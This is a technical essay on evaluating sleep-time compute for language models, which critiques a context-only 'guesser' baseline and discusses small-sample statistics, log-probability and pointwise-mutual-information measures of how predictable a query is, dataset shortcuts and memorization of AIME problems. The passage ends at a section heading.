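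Lin and colleagues rest their conclusion on a comparison with sleep-time compute. The trouble is that nearly any competent method that reads the query will beat one that doesn't, even if it did no preparation at all. If lucky answers are negligible and the method that sees the query solves a share *s* of all items, its lead over the guesser is *s* − *ms*, or *s*(1 − *m*). Two very different benchmarks can then produce the same lead:

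| | Easy problems, obvious queries | Hard problems, obscure queries |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate, *m* | 70% | 5% |
| Solving rate, *s* | 95% | 30% |
| Guesser's score | 66.5% | 1.5% |
| Score with the query | 95% | 30% |
| Lead over the guesser | 28.5 points | 28.5 points |

On both benchmarks, an evaluator could report that the method beats the guesser by a wide margin. This lead shows that the query carries information the guesser didn't have, which would be true of any benchmark where the guesser is sometimes wrong. It doesn't show that the queries are hard to predict, since a model can predict most of those in the left-hand column.

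The guesser's absolute score distinguishes the two cases. A guesser that scores 66.5% on free-form mathematics problems must be predicting many of the queries or getting the answers some other way, even if the other method scores much higher. For the same reason, the apparent score of more than 20% on AIME deserves more attention than the gap between it and the other method's score. A low score is harder to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy on the full input. If the model could solve only 2% of the items when given the whole problem, a guesser's score of 1.5% would suggest that it had predicted about three quarters of the queries.

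An evaluator who tests the same model with and without the query can also compare the results item by item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for any two systems tested on the same questions. Many of the same questions are usually hard for both systems, and subtracting one score from the other cancels out this shared difficulty. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing by item halves the variance of the estimated difference.

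To measure how much prediction contributes to a prepared system, evaluators also need a control that prepares without predicting. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) includes one in its tests of an agent that gathers information during idle time. When the agent gathered information without forecasting the user's needs, it used an average of 69,800 tokens per scenario and reduced the study's measure of user effort by 1.1% compared with an agent that did nothing in advance. When it forecast those needs and gathered information for them, the reduction was 11.7%, so most of the benefit came from aiming the work at likely needs. A context-only baseline can't show this because it removes the query from the test rather than prediction from the preparation.

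### How much 60 problems can show

Stateful AIME has only 60 items, so chance considerably affects the guesser's score. The usual standard error of a proportion is the square root of *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*, where *A* is the proportion of items answered correctly and *n* is the number of items. If the guesser gets every item wrong, this formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 60 misses don't prove that the guesser could never succeed.

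The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula when there are many items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using the formula on small benchmarks. They simulated tests with known true accuracy and found that, even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

A better calculation finds how accurate the guesser could be before 60 misses in a row became implausible. If its true accuracy is *a*, the chance of missing all 60 is (1 − *a*)⁶⁰. This chance drops to 5% when *a* is 4.9%, which is the 95% upper bound. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, allows for error on both sides and ends at 6.0%. With the 30 problems from one year, the first bound would be 9.5%.

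The limit on the match rate is looser than the limit on accuracy, because the guesser fails to solve some of the queries it matches. If accuracy is at most 4.9%, a guesser that solves half of the queries it matches could be matching about 10% of all queries, and one that solves a fifth could be matching nearly a quarter. A score of zero out of 60 would therefore rule out a benchmark full of obvious queries only if the guesser was reasonably good at solving them.

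The actual AIME scores were apparently well above zero, but they are just as imprecise. For example, seven correct answers out of 30 would be a score of 23%, with a Wilson interval from about 12% to 41%.

Running the test again doesn't solve this. Lin and colleagues averaged their main AIME results over three runs for o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and over ten for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose results were noisier. Miller splits a score's variance into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the model's inconsistency on the same question. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. In his example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, three runs reduce the total variance by 44% and ten by 60%, and no number of runs could reduce it by more than two thirds.

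Ten runs of 60 problems are not 600 independent trials. A guesser that misses a query because nothing in the context points to it will probably miss it on all ten runs, so the last nine add very little information. If the guesser failed every time, counting 600 trials would put the upper bound on its success rate at 0.5%, a tenth of what the evidence supports.

Whether the choice of questions matters depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions that they represent. Lin and colleagues make a claim about the questions "in our datasets", so only the 60 problems matter, and repeated runs are a sensible way to reduce the error. But their plot of the guesser leaves out the 30 problems from 2025, so even this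 claim requires some generalisation, and a claim that contest problems usually have unpredictable endings would require much more.

The grade-school sets have these difficulties too, despite their size, because their items are not independent. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 5,000 problems per set from 100 templates, with 50 versions of each that differ in names and numbers. A guesser that misses the query in one version will probably miss it in most of the others. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how similar the results are within each group of related items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the ordinary one.

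The effect could be greater here. Suppose the guesser scored 10% on P1. Treating all 5,000 items as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the 50 versions of each template always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 100 independent results and the standard error would be 3 points. An evaluator would then need new templates to measure predictability more precisely, because more versions of the Yusuf's vineyard template would add almost no information.

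## How can the predictability of a query be measured directly?

The guesser's score depends on how well it predicts the query, but also on its arithmetic and on luck. An evaluator can instead give a language model the context followed by the real query and measure the probability the model assigns to the query's words. This leaves out the arithmetic because the model doesn't have to produce an answer.

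### The probability of the real query

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole query is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the context and on the earlier tokens of the query. Researchers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying:

log P(q|c) = log P(q₁|c) + log P(q₂|c, q₁) + … + log P(qₙ|c, q₁, …, qₙ₋₁)

Take the invented context "Mara has 12 eggs and uses 5 of them in a cake" and the query "How many eggs are left?" A model might assign these probabilities:

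| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| How | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| many | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| eggs | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| are | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| left | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| ? | 0.9 | −0.11 |

The logarithms add up to −2.84 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 5.8%. This score can't be higher than zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the query.

The 5.8% is the probability of one exact wording. The same model might give 10.5% to "How many eggs does Mara have left?", which means the same thing. The probability that the model generates this question in some form is then at least 16.3%, so the score for either wording alone understates how predictable the question is. An evaluator could instead have the model write several hundred queries and count how many match the real one in meaning. But that count would be zero for almost any rare query, whereas log P(q|c) still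 distinguishes a one-in-a-million query from a one-in-a-billion one.

The evaluator also needs a model whose token probabilities are available. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that most leading closed models don't provide them. That is probably why Lin and colleagues scored their queries with Llama2-70B, an open model, although they tested OpenAI models on these problems. A query that was predictable for Llama2-70B may not have been equally predictable for the model that wrote the notes.

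### Larger gains on predictable queries

Lin and colleagues expected sleep-time compute to help most when the query follows naturally from the context. To test this, they scored every query in Stateful GSM-Symbolic for predictability with the base version of Llama2-70B, which continues text and was not trained as a chat assistant. They divided each set into five equal groups by score. Within each group, they compared accuracy with sleep-time compute to accuracy with ordinary test-time compute, using the prompt that asks for a single-sentence answer.

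In both P1 and P2, the advantage of sleep-time compute grew as the queries became more predictable. The tested model was GPT-4o-mini, according to the plot in Snell's dissertation. Lin and colleagues don't give the numbers, but the plot's axis runs from 0 to 50 percentage points for P1 and from 0 to 40 for P2, so the largest gaps were probably about that size. Neither axis has marks below zero, so preparation probably didn't lower accuracy in any group.

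The choice of budget makes large gaps more likely, because notes help most when a model can do little work of its own. The experiment doesn't show whether predictable queries still benefited at the largest budgets, where the overall advantage disappeared.

The trend is also based on fewer distinct problems than the size of the dataset suggests. Each fifth of P1 has 1,000 items, but the 50 versions of a template will tend to be in the same fifth, so each fifth may contain only about 20 different problems.

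### Short queries have a head start

Lin and colleagues publish the items with the highest and lowest scores in each set, all of which have come up in earlier examples.

| Item | Predictability | Words in the query | Calculations in the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yusuf's grapes | Highest in P1 | 9 | 3 |
| Walk to the grocery store | Lowest in P1 | 28 | 5 |
| The juggler's 240 balls | Highest in P2 | 8 | 7 |
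| Walk to the gym | Lowest in P2 | 23 | 3 |

The most predictable queries are about a third as long as the least predictable ones. Four items can't establish a pattern, but a plain sum of logarithms would tend to produce this difference. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in multiple-choice tests, where a raw score can favour short answers because every additional token lowers it.

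Suppose one query has 10 tokens that cost 2 nats each, and another has 30 tokens that cost 1 nat each. The short query scores −20 and the long one −30, so the short one ranks as more predictable. Yet the model gave each token of the long query a probability of about 37% on average, compared with 14% for the short one. (These are geometric averages, which multiply the probabilities instead of adding them.)

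Lin and colleagues describe their score as "the log-probability of the question given the context" and mention no correction for length. Snell's dissertation uses the same description. Unless the released code includes a step missing from the paper, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the question's words. If each word of the nine-word question about Yusuf's grapes had a log-probability of −1.5 nats, the question would score −13.5. The 28-word question about the grocery store could score higher only if its words averaged above −0.48 nats, a probability of about 62% per word. That is hardly possible for a question that introduces a coffee stop.

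The plain sum is still the right measure of how likely a model is to produce the exact query, since a longer query contains more to get right. It is harder to use the sum to explain why notes help, because each query is the last sentence of a problem, and a short last sentence usually means that more of the problem was in the context. Notes would then help more with short queries even if the model never tried to guess them.

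The simplest correction is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. This needs no further model calls, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out. In the example above, the averages per token are −2 for the short query and −1 for the long one, so the ranking reverses. Dividing by the number of bytes instead makes the result independent of how a model splits words into tokens.

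An average can also mislead, because many easy words can outweigh one that is almost impossible to guess. Suppose the grocery-store query has 28 tokens, of which 27 contribute 0.3 nats each and the number 48 contributes 4.6, for an average of 0.45 nats. If the query about grapes has nine tokens at 0.7 nats each, it ranks as less predictable, although the guesser has a fair chance of guessing "2 years" and almost none of guessing a 48-minute coffee stop. The average also doesn't give the probability of the query. *MARS* (2024), a method for estimating how uncertain a model is about its answers, notes that length-normalised scores don't form a real probability distribution.

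Such choices can change conclusions. Qian and colleagues scored the same six Norwegian models in two ways and got largely opposite rankings. The two methods differed in four respects besides length correction, so the correction may account for only part of the reversal. Lin and colleagues could easily have checked their own result by re-sorting the items by average score, and then by query length alone. If length alone gave the same trend, their plot would be weak evidence that predictability matters.

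### Simple queries and foreseeable queries

Difficulty could also explain part of the trend, since the more predictable queries tend to be simpler. If a query still needs several calculations after the model has read its notes, a one-sentence answer will probably be wrong with or without the notes, and the gap will be close to zero. If only one calculation remains, the notes can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The gap would then grow as the queries became simpler, whether or not they were predictable.

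The published items show that a problem with a simple query isn't always simple. The juggler item has the most predictable query, but it takes seven calculations from start to finish, while the walk to the gym takes three. The juggler query is simple because the context contains nearly all the work. This makes the item ideal for sleep-time compute, since a model without notes has to do seven calculations in one sentence, while a model with good notes has to do at most one.

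Difficulty can also work against the trend. A model without notes will often solve a problem that is easy throughout, which leaves less room for improvement. Liu, Qi and colleagues found that predictability and ordinary accuracy tend to rise together. They had models answer questions from the same retrieved documents in different orders. With 20 documents, LLaMA-3-8B answered 52.1% of the questions correctly when the order made the question most probable and 46.9% when it made the question least probable. The questions and documents were the same in both conditions, so question length and subject cannot explain the difference.

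That result concerns models that see the whole input, so the effect would tend to raise both scores that Lin and colleagues compared. The gap between them could widen or narrow, depending on which score rises more. A fairer test would compare predictable and unpredictable queries that are similar in length and require the same number of calculations after preparation.

Multi-Query GSM-Symbolic would suit this test well because each of its contexts has about eleven queries. An evaluator could prepare one set of notes per context and check whether the notes help more with that context's predictable queries. Those queries would all share the same story and notes, so the evaluator would only need to control for differences between the queries themselves.

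### What the context adds

Some queries are likely whatever the context. "How many are there in total?" could follow thousands of word problems. To find out how much a particular context contributes, an evaluator can subtract the query's score without the context:

log P(q|c) − log P(q)

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information of the query and the context. If the question about Mara's eggs has a probability of 5.8% after its context and one in a million without it, the context makes the question about 58,000 times more likely, and the pointwise mutual information is about 11 nats. The value is zero if the context doesn't change the query's probability and negative if the context makes the query less likely.

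The subtraction requires a second calculation for each query, and *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, avoids it for multiple-choice answers unless there is a strong reason to use it. The evaluator also has to choose what replaces the context. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* lists an empty string, a marker for the start of a text and a placeholder such as "Answer:" as options. None of these is ideal for word problems. Even an ordinary word-problem question is improbable after an empty string, because few texts begin with such a question. The context of an unrelated problem from the same benchmark would be a better comparison, since the difference would then show what the query's own story adds beyond the fact that the text is a word problem.

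The subtraction does not remove the effect of length either, and may reverse it. Suppose that each token of the two queries in the earlier example costs 2 nats more without the context:

| | Short query | Long query |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 30 |
| Cost per token with the context | 2 nats | 1 nat |
| Cost per token without the context | 4 nats | 3 nats |
| log P(q given c) | −20 | −30 |
| Average per token | −2 | −1 |
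| log P(q given c) − log P(q) | 20 | 60 |
| The same difference per token | 2 | 2 |

The short query is more predictable by the plain sum, while the long query is more predictable by the average and by the difference. If the evaluator also divides the difference by length, the two queries tie. A long query that repeats names and places from the story will generally count as predictable by the difference, because those words are easy to predict with the context and hard to predict without it.

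A query can have high pointwise mutual information with its context and still be hard to guess. If a context raises a query's probability from one in a hundred trillion to one in a hundred million, the difference in log probability is nearly 14 nats, but a guesser will almost certainly not guess it. In the AIME lottery problem, "Find *m* + *n*" might have a probability of 90% with the context and 20% in an average AIME problem. The difference is only 1.5 nats, even though the guesser would nearly always be right. log P(q|c) is therefore the better measure of whether a query is predictable, though pointwise mutual information is useful for finding out why.

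### Usable information

All of these scores depend on the model that computes them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes that dependence part of its definition of information. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the message is useless to a reader who can't. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class of models, *V*, that the evaluator chooses.

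Applied to contexts *C* and queries *Q*, their definition has two parts. H_V(Q) is the lowest average cost, −log P(q), that any model in the class can achieve without the context. H_V(Q|C) is the lowest average cost with it. Usable information is the reduction:

I_V(C → Q) = H_V(Q) − H_V(Q|C)

On this definition, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. In Shannon's theory, processing a text can never increase the information it carries about something else. The enriched notes *c′* come from the context alone, so by Shannon's measure they add nothing for someone who already has the context and the query, but by Xu and colleagues' measure they can add a great deal for a model that must answer in one sentence. Lin and colleagues compare their notes to representation learning, in which a system converts raw data into a form that is easier to use. Xu and colleagues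 give representation learning as a main example of how processing creates usable information.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) extended the measure to single items. The procedure trains one copy of a model on inputs with their labels and a second copy on the labels with empty inputs. For each held-out item, it then subtracts the second copy's log-probability for the correct label from the first copy's. To apply this to queries, an evaluator would train the first copy to predict queries from their contexts and the second to predict them from an empty input. The second copy would learn patterns common to the benchmark's queries, such as typical openings, so those patterns would not count as information from the context.

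They applied the method to SNLI, a test of whether a premise supports a hypothesis, and withheld parts of the input. Both sentences together gave BERT, a language model from 2018, an average of 1.06 to 1.31 bits of usable information about the label, depending on which of the three labels was correct. The hypothesis alone gave it about 0.57 bits, and the premise alone almost none. The result concerns labels, so it does not show whether BERT could have predicted the hypothesis from the premise.

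The meaning of the measure depends greatly on what the model has to predict. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) treats a high value as a sign of an easy item, which is reasonable when the input is the whole problem and the target is its answer. When the input is the context and the target is the query, a high value indicates that the context helps to predict the query. An evaluator who calculated both values for every item could separate predictability from difficulty much better than Lin and colleagues' comparison does.

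A conditional version, which *Data Checklist* (2024) includes among its tools for testing datasets, measures how much usable information one input adds to others that the model already has. In a hate-speech dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words had 0.490 bits of usable information about the label, and still had 0.482 bits beyond what the text's sentiment provided. For sleep-time compute, the same calculation could measure how much information the notes add about the answer when the model already has the context and the query.

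The main drawback is the need to train a model. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates become more reliable with more data and less reliable with a more flexible class of models. Large language models are very flexible and Stateful AIME has only 60 problems, so estimates from that combination would be among the least reliable. Stateful GSM-Symbolic has enough items, but an evaluator would have to put all versions of a template in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the model could learn the query about Yusuf's grapes from 40 versions and recall it for the other ten.

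Results also apply only to the chosen class of models and collection of items. A more capable class predicts queries at least as well both with and without the context, so the difference between the two may rise or fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of labels and left open-ended text for future work. The formula still works for open-ended queries, because a language model can assign a probability to any query, but the problems with length and exact wording apply again.

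### A predictable fifth

A guesser's average score can be low even if a large part of the benchmark is easy to predict. Suppose the guesser matches 80% of the queries in the most predictable fifth and 2% of the rest. In a set the size of P1, it would predict 800 of the 1,000 queries in that fifth, but its overall match rate would be 17.6%. If it solves half of the queries it matches, and lucky answers are negligible, it scores 8.8%, which most evaluators would take as a sign that the queries are hard to guess.

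Predictable items can have a large effect on the main result. If preparation raises accuracy by 50 points in the predictable fifth and by 10 points everywhere else, the average gain is 18 points. Of those, 10 come from the predictable items, where a stored guess would have done nearly as well as reusable notes.

The plot by Lin and colleagues shows that gains are concentrated in this way, but not that the top fifth is easy to guess. Every benchmark has a most predictable fifth, even if none of its queries are predictable. The log-probabilities alone don't show whether a query is easy to guess either. At 1.5 nats per word, the exact wording of the question about Yusuf's grapes would have a probability of about one in 730,000, even though its topic is obvious.

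Lin and colleagues ran both the guesser and the Llama2-70B scoring on Stateful GSM-Symbolic, so they could have reported the guesser's accuracy separately for each fifth. A sharp rise in the top fifth would have shown that part of the benchmark is predictable, which the average hides. Flat accuracy would have meant either that the guesser failed to solve queries it had foreseen or that the log-probabilities mostly reflected something other than predictability, such as length. A fifth of Stateful AIME is only 12 problems, which is too few for a reliable score, but someone could read each guess next to the real query.

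## When a model succeeds without the question, what is it using?

The plot for the 2024 AIME problems suggests that o1 and o3-mini each answered more than a fifth of them correctly without seeing the final sentence. Those sentences may be fairly easy to predict, but a model can also answer correctly without predicting them. It may have learned which answers tend to go with which material, or it may remember the problem from training. The context may also contain wording that is there only because of the question. Researchers have found evidence of all these effects, mostly on other kinds of benchmark.

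### Patterns in the dataset

Kaushik and Lipton used passage-only models to test how well a model can answer without knowing the question. They took reading tests made up of passages, questions and answers, and randomly reassigned the questions while keeping each passage with its answer. A model trained on this data could learn nothing useful from the questions.

One of the tests was bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with short stories generated from templates, using a vocabulary of only 150 words. The passage-only model got more than half of the answers right on 14 of the tasks. It scored 86% on task 2 and 85% on task 7, compared with 100% and 94% for a model trained with the real questions. On task 3 it scored 60%, while the model with the real questions scored 39% and had evidently not learned to use them. Template stories make it easy to answer without the question. For instance, if the stories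 in a task usually end in the place the question asks about, a model can learn to answer with the last place named.

How impressive 50% is depends on the task. Task 6 has yes-or-no questions, so the passage-only model's 48% there is no better than tossing a coin. Chance matters just as much on the other datasets:

| Dataset | Full input | Passage only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 77.8% | 38.3% | About 4% |
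| Who-did-What (strict version) | 67.0% | 52.2% | About 29% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 40.8% | 10% |
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 79.1 | 14.8 | Very low |

Kaushik and Lipton single out SQuAD and CNN as the better-designed tests. SQuAD deserves the praise, since its answers are phrases the model has to pick out of a paragraph, and without the question the model got less than a fifth of its full score. The case for CNN is weaker. Each CNN item takes a summary sentence from a news article and removes a name, which the model has to choose from about 26 in the article. Given only the article, the model still chose correctly about ten times as often as chance and half as often as the full model, presumably because many summary sentences are about whoever the article mentions most.

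To prevent this, Who-did-What leaves out items that simple rules could solve, such as choosing the name that appears first or most often. The passage-only model still came within 15 points of the full model, so it must have found patterns that this filter missed. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it learned facts about particular people. A model can't do that on CNN, which replaces names with codes.

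In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) left the training data unchanged and deleted the questions only at test time. BERT-large's score on SQuAD fell from 91.5 to 12.0 when they deleted every word of the question, and to 15.2 when they kept only the question word, such as "who" or "when". On MCTest, which has stories with four answer options per question, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 61.6% without the question. The options alone don't explain that score, because accuracy dropped to 35.3% when the researchers deleted the story as well. The model was probably choosing options that fitted the story, which is often enough when the wrong ones don't fit.

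Without seeing the questions, the model scored 50.1 on a later version of SQuAD by responding "no answer" to every item. Almost half of the questions in this version have no answer in the passage, which is why it seems much easier than the earlier version when the questions are removed.

Patterns like these are less useful on the mathematics benchmarks of Lin and colleagues, because the guesser has to produce a number instead of choosing from a short list. The guesser also had no training on shuffled versions of those benchmarks, so it could use only habits it already had, though these can still produce correct answers. For example, a model might always calculate the size of the last group in the context, without forming any question. This gives the correct answer, 10, for the juggler with 800 balls. For the juggler with 240 balls, it gives 30, the number of marked cyan golf balls, instead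 of 34. An evaluator could run this rule as a separate baseline to see how many of the guesser's points it accounts for.

### Working out the missing question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on multiple-choice benchmarks, showing them the answer choices without the question. It used three benchmarks: ARC, which has school science questions, MMLU, which covers college subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama-2 70B on HellaSwag, which reached 58.5% accuracy. People wrote the correct endings in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may explain much of that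 gain.

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether the models were relying on memory. They gave the models the question with choices that were blank, missing or all identical, and asked for the letter of the correct one. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models beat the majority baseline only once, and barely. This makes exact memory an unlikely explanation, but the test would not detect a model that had seen the same items with the choices in another order.

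They also showed the models one choice at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did less well this way than when they saw all the choices together. The models were therefore using the relationships between the choices, which can indicate what the question was, as well as recognising answers that looked right in isolation.

To test that idea, the researchers had each model guess the missing question and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was close to what it was when the models only picked an answer. As a control, the researchers replaced the guessed question with a random one from the same test, and accuracy was lower in 11 of the 12 combinations. The guessed questions therefore contained some useful information.

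Balepur and colleagues read 100 of the questions that Llama-2 guessed for ARC, 50 from cases where it chose the correct answer and 50 from cases where it didn't. In the correct cases, 43 of the guessed questions had an answer among the choices, and 42% of those 43, or about 18, had the same meaning as the original. In the other 32 or so, the model was right without having guessed the original question, which is much easier with four choices than with a free-form number. None of the guesses in the 50 failures matched the original, but 41 of them were answerable and the model usually answered them correctly, so most of the failures came from guessing the wrong question.

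Newer models write out much more of their reasoning, which makes it easier to study. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 of them on ARC, MMLU and a graduate-level benchmark, SuperGPQA. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC from the choices alone. Reasoning before answering improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the models also had the question. Giving GPT-5 Mini a larger reasoning budget helped only slightly. This suggests that a small budget isn't always what limits guessing, although choosing between four science answers takes much less work than solving an AIME problem.

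The researchers sorted 180 of the written explanations for ARC by strategy. Some models recalled facts about each choice or ruled out choices that were false. Others looked for something that most of the choices had in common, and some guessed the question. When an explanation included a guessed question, the guess matched the original 83% of the time if the final answer was correct and 9% of the time if it was wrong. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%.

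The 83% is not directly comparable with the 42% from the earlier study. Llama-2 had to write a question for every item, while the newer models could leave it out and presumably mentioned one only when the choices made it fairly obvious. A model's written explanation may also differ from what led it to its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked the explanations in several ways, for example by planting clues in the choices to see if the models would mention them, but they still treat the explanations as soft evidence.

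Some of the strategies had nothing to do with the subject. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. Another item asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, but its reason was that the other three belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which would also be a correct answer. Gemini picked the bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong. Rewriting an item like this shows whether a model has inferred what the item is about, because it removes the superficial clue without changing the missing question.

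*BenchMarker* compares guessed questions with the originals on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The same comparison would have suited the AIME problems. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models answer correctly without the question and their guessed question is neither an exact match nor a knowledge match for the original. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the items correctly without the question, but only 6% had a shortcut by this definition. The corresponding figures were 49% and 12% on MMLU, and 84% and 31% on HellaSwag.

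The 6% may be too low. The models in *BenchMarker* guess the question after choosing an answer, so they may be fitting a question to an answer they chose for another reason. A good guess therefore doesn't show that they used the question. The judge that compares the questions is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators 82% of the time. *BenchMarker* also found that 47% of the TruthfulQA items it checked appear online, so the models may have memorized some of the questions they seemed to infer. An evaluator running a context-only baseline could avoid the first problem by having the guesser write down its query before it does any calculation.

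*BenchMarker* treats it as a good sign when the question a model infers matches the real one, because a model that works out the question and answers it has used the knowledge the item tests. For a benchmark of advance preparation, the same match is evidence that the question was predictable, which the context-only baseline is meant to detect.

### Remembering the problem

A model that saw a problem in training may be able to supply the missing question without inferring it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test for this with partial-prompt completion. They cut a problem off partway through, let the model continue the text, and check whether the continuation reproduces the rest of the problem word for word and whether it contains the correct answer. They wanted to explain why Qwen models, an open family from Alibaba, improved on mathematics benchmarks even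 when researchers rewarded them at random during training.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". It continued exactly as the original problem does, with the condition that 2²⁴ be a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Nothing in the opening words suggests the number 2²⁴. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question.

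This problem comes from MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. Llama's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and Qwen answered 2% correctly.

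Wu and colleagues ran the same test on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 30 from each year. The 2025 exam took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the model can't have seen it in training. As counts of problems, its results were:

| Share of the problem shown | 2024: rest reproduced exactly | 2025: rest reproduced exactly | 2024: correct answers | 2025: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
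| 100% | – | – | 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 17 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The model solved as many of the 2024 problems when it saw less than half of each one as when it saw the whole text. On the 2025 problems, it lost almost all its correct answers when the last fifth was missing. A model reasoning from the text should have shown this drop in both years. A difference of four problems could be due to chance, but the averages over 16 attempts per problem show the same contrast. When the model saw only the first 40% of each problem instead of all of it, accuracy fell from 18.3% to 14.2% for 2024 and from 6.9% to zero for 2025.

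In the 80% row, the model reproduced the final 20% of five 2025 problems word for word without having seen them, and Llama did so for three. Some AIME endings are evidently so conventional that a small model can write them exactly, and it might match more if paraphrases counted. The 17 exact completions for 2024 probably include both conventional endings and remembered ones. If endings were about equally conventional in both years, memory would account for roughly 12 of the 17.

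When the last fifth was missing, the Qwen model got only one of the 2025 answers right, so an evaluator who looked only at the answers would have missed most of the evidence that these endings were predictable.

The split AIME problems of Lin and colleagues are open to the same effect. Their guesser sees everything except the last sentence, and in many problems that is well over 80% of the text. This is a very strong cue for a model that has seen the problem before, and the 2024 problems and their solutions are widely available online. OpenAI released o1 and o3-mini after the 2024 exam and doesn't publish their training data, so outsiders can't rule out that the models had seen the exam. The Qwen results don't show that they had, since Qwen models are different models from another company.

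The plot of the guesser's scores leaves out the 2025 problems, which would have been a useful control. OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, days before that year's exam, and o1 came out earlier. If the models had scored about as well on the 2025 contexts as on the 2024 ones, memory would have been an unlikely explanation for their success. But with 30 problems per year, only a large difference would have been convincing, and the two exams may not be equally hard.

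Asking a chat model to complete a problem doesn't always reveal whether it has memorized the problem. Wu and colleagues found that the completion rate depends on how the model was trained and prompted. Given 60% of each 2024 AIME problem, the base version of Qwen3-14B reproduced the rest of the text for 10 problems, while the chat version reproduced none. The chat version may still have retained much of this knowledge without writing it out on request. When Wu and colleagues put the MATH-500 fragments into Qwen's chat format, the share that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, answered correctly fell from 53.6% to 20.2%.

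Searching the web for the items avoids this difficulty, but it tests whether a model could have seen an item, which is only weak evidence that the model remembers it. *BenchMarker* searches for each question with its answer and has a model judge whether any of the results contain the item. On MMLU, the models it tested scored 85% on items that appear online and 75% on the rest. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, however, they did slightly worse on the items that appear online.

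### Fresh and altered problems

The most reliable way to rule out memory is to use problems that didn't exist when the model was trained. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. Random rewards no longer reliably improved Qwen's performance on these problems, which supports their view that the earlier gains came from remembered answers. Their expressions wouldn't work for a context-only baseline, though, because the second half of a random expression can't be predicted from the first, so a model would fail for reasons unrelated to memory. A context-only baseline needs new stories with the same sort of connection between context and query as the old ones.

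An evaluator can also alter an existing context so that the natural question stays the same but its answer changes. For example, the AIME token game, whose answer is 809, could be changed so that players remove one or three tokens instead of one or four. Every move then removes an odd number of tokens, so Bob wins whenever the starting number is even, which is the case for 1,012 of the starting numbers up to 2024. A guesser that answers 809 is answering the old problem from memory, while one that answers 1,012 has used the new rule, although it may still have taken the question or the limit of 2024 from memory.

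The items in Stateful GSM-Symbolic already have new names and numbers, so remembering an answer is of little use, but remembering the question could still help. Mirzadeh and colleagues made their templates from GSM8K, an older set of grade-school problems that many websites have copied. A model that recognises the original story could recall its question and calculate the answer with the new numbers. The extra clauses in P1 and P2 make this harder but don't rule it out. To test for it, an evaluator would have to change the story enough that the old question no longer makes sense, then check whether the model still answers that question.

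### Traces of the question in the context

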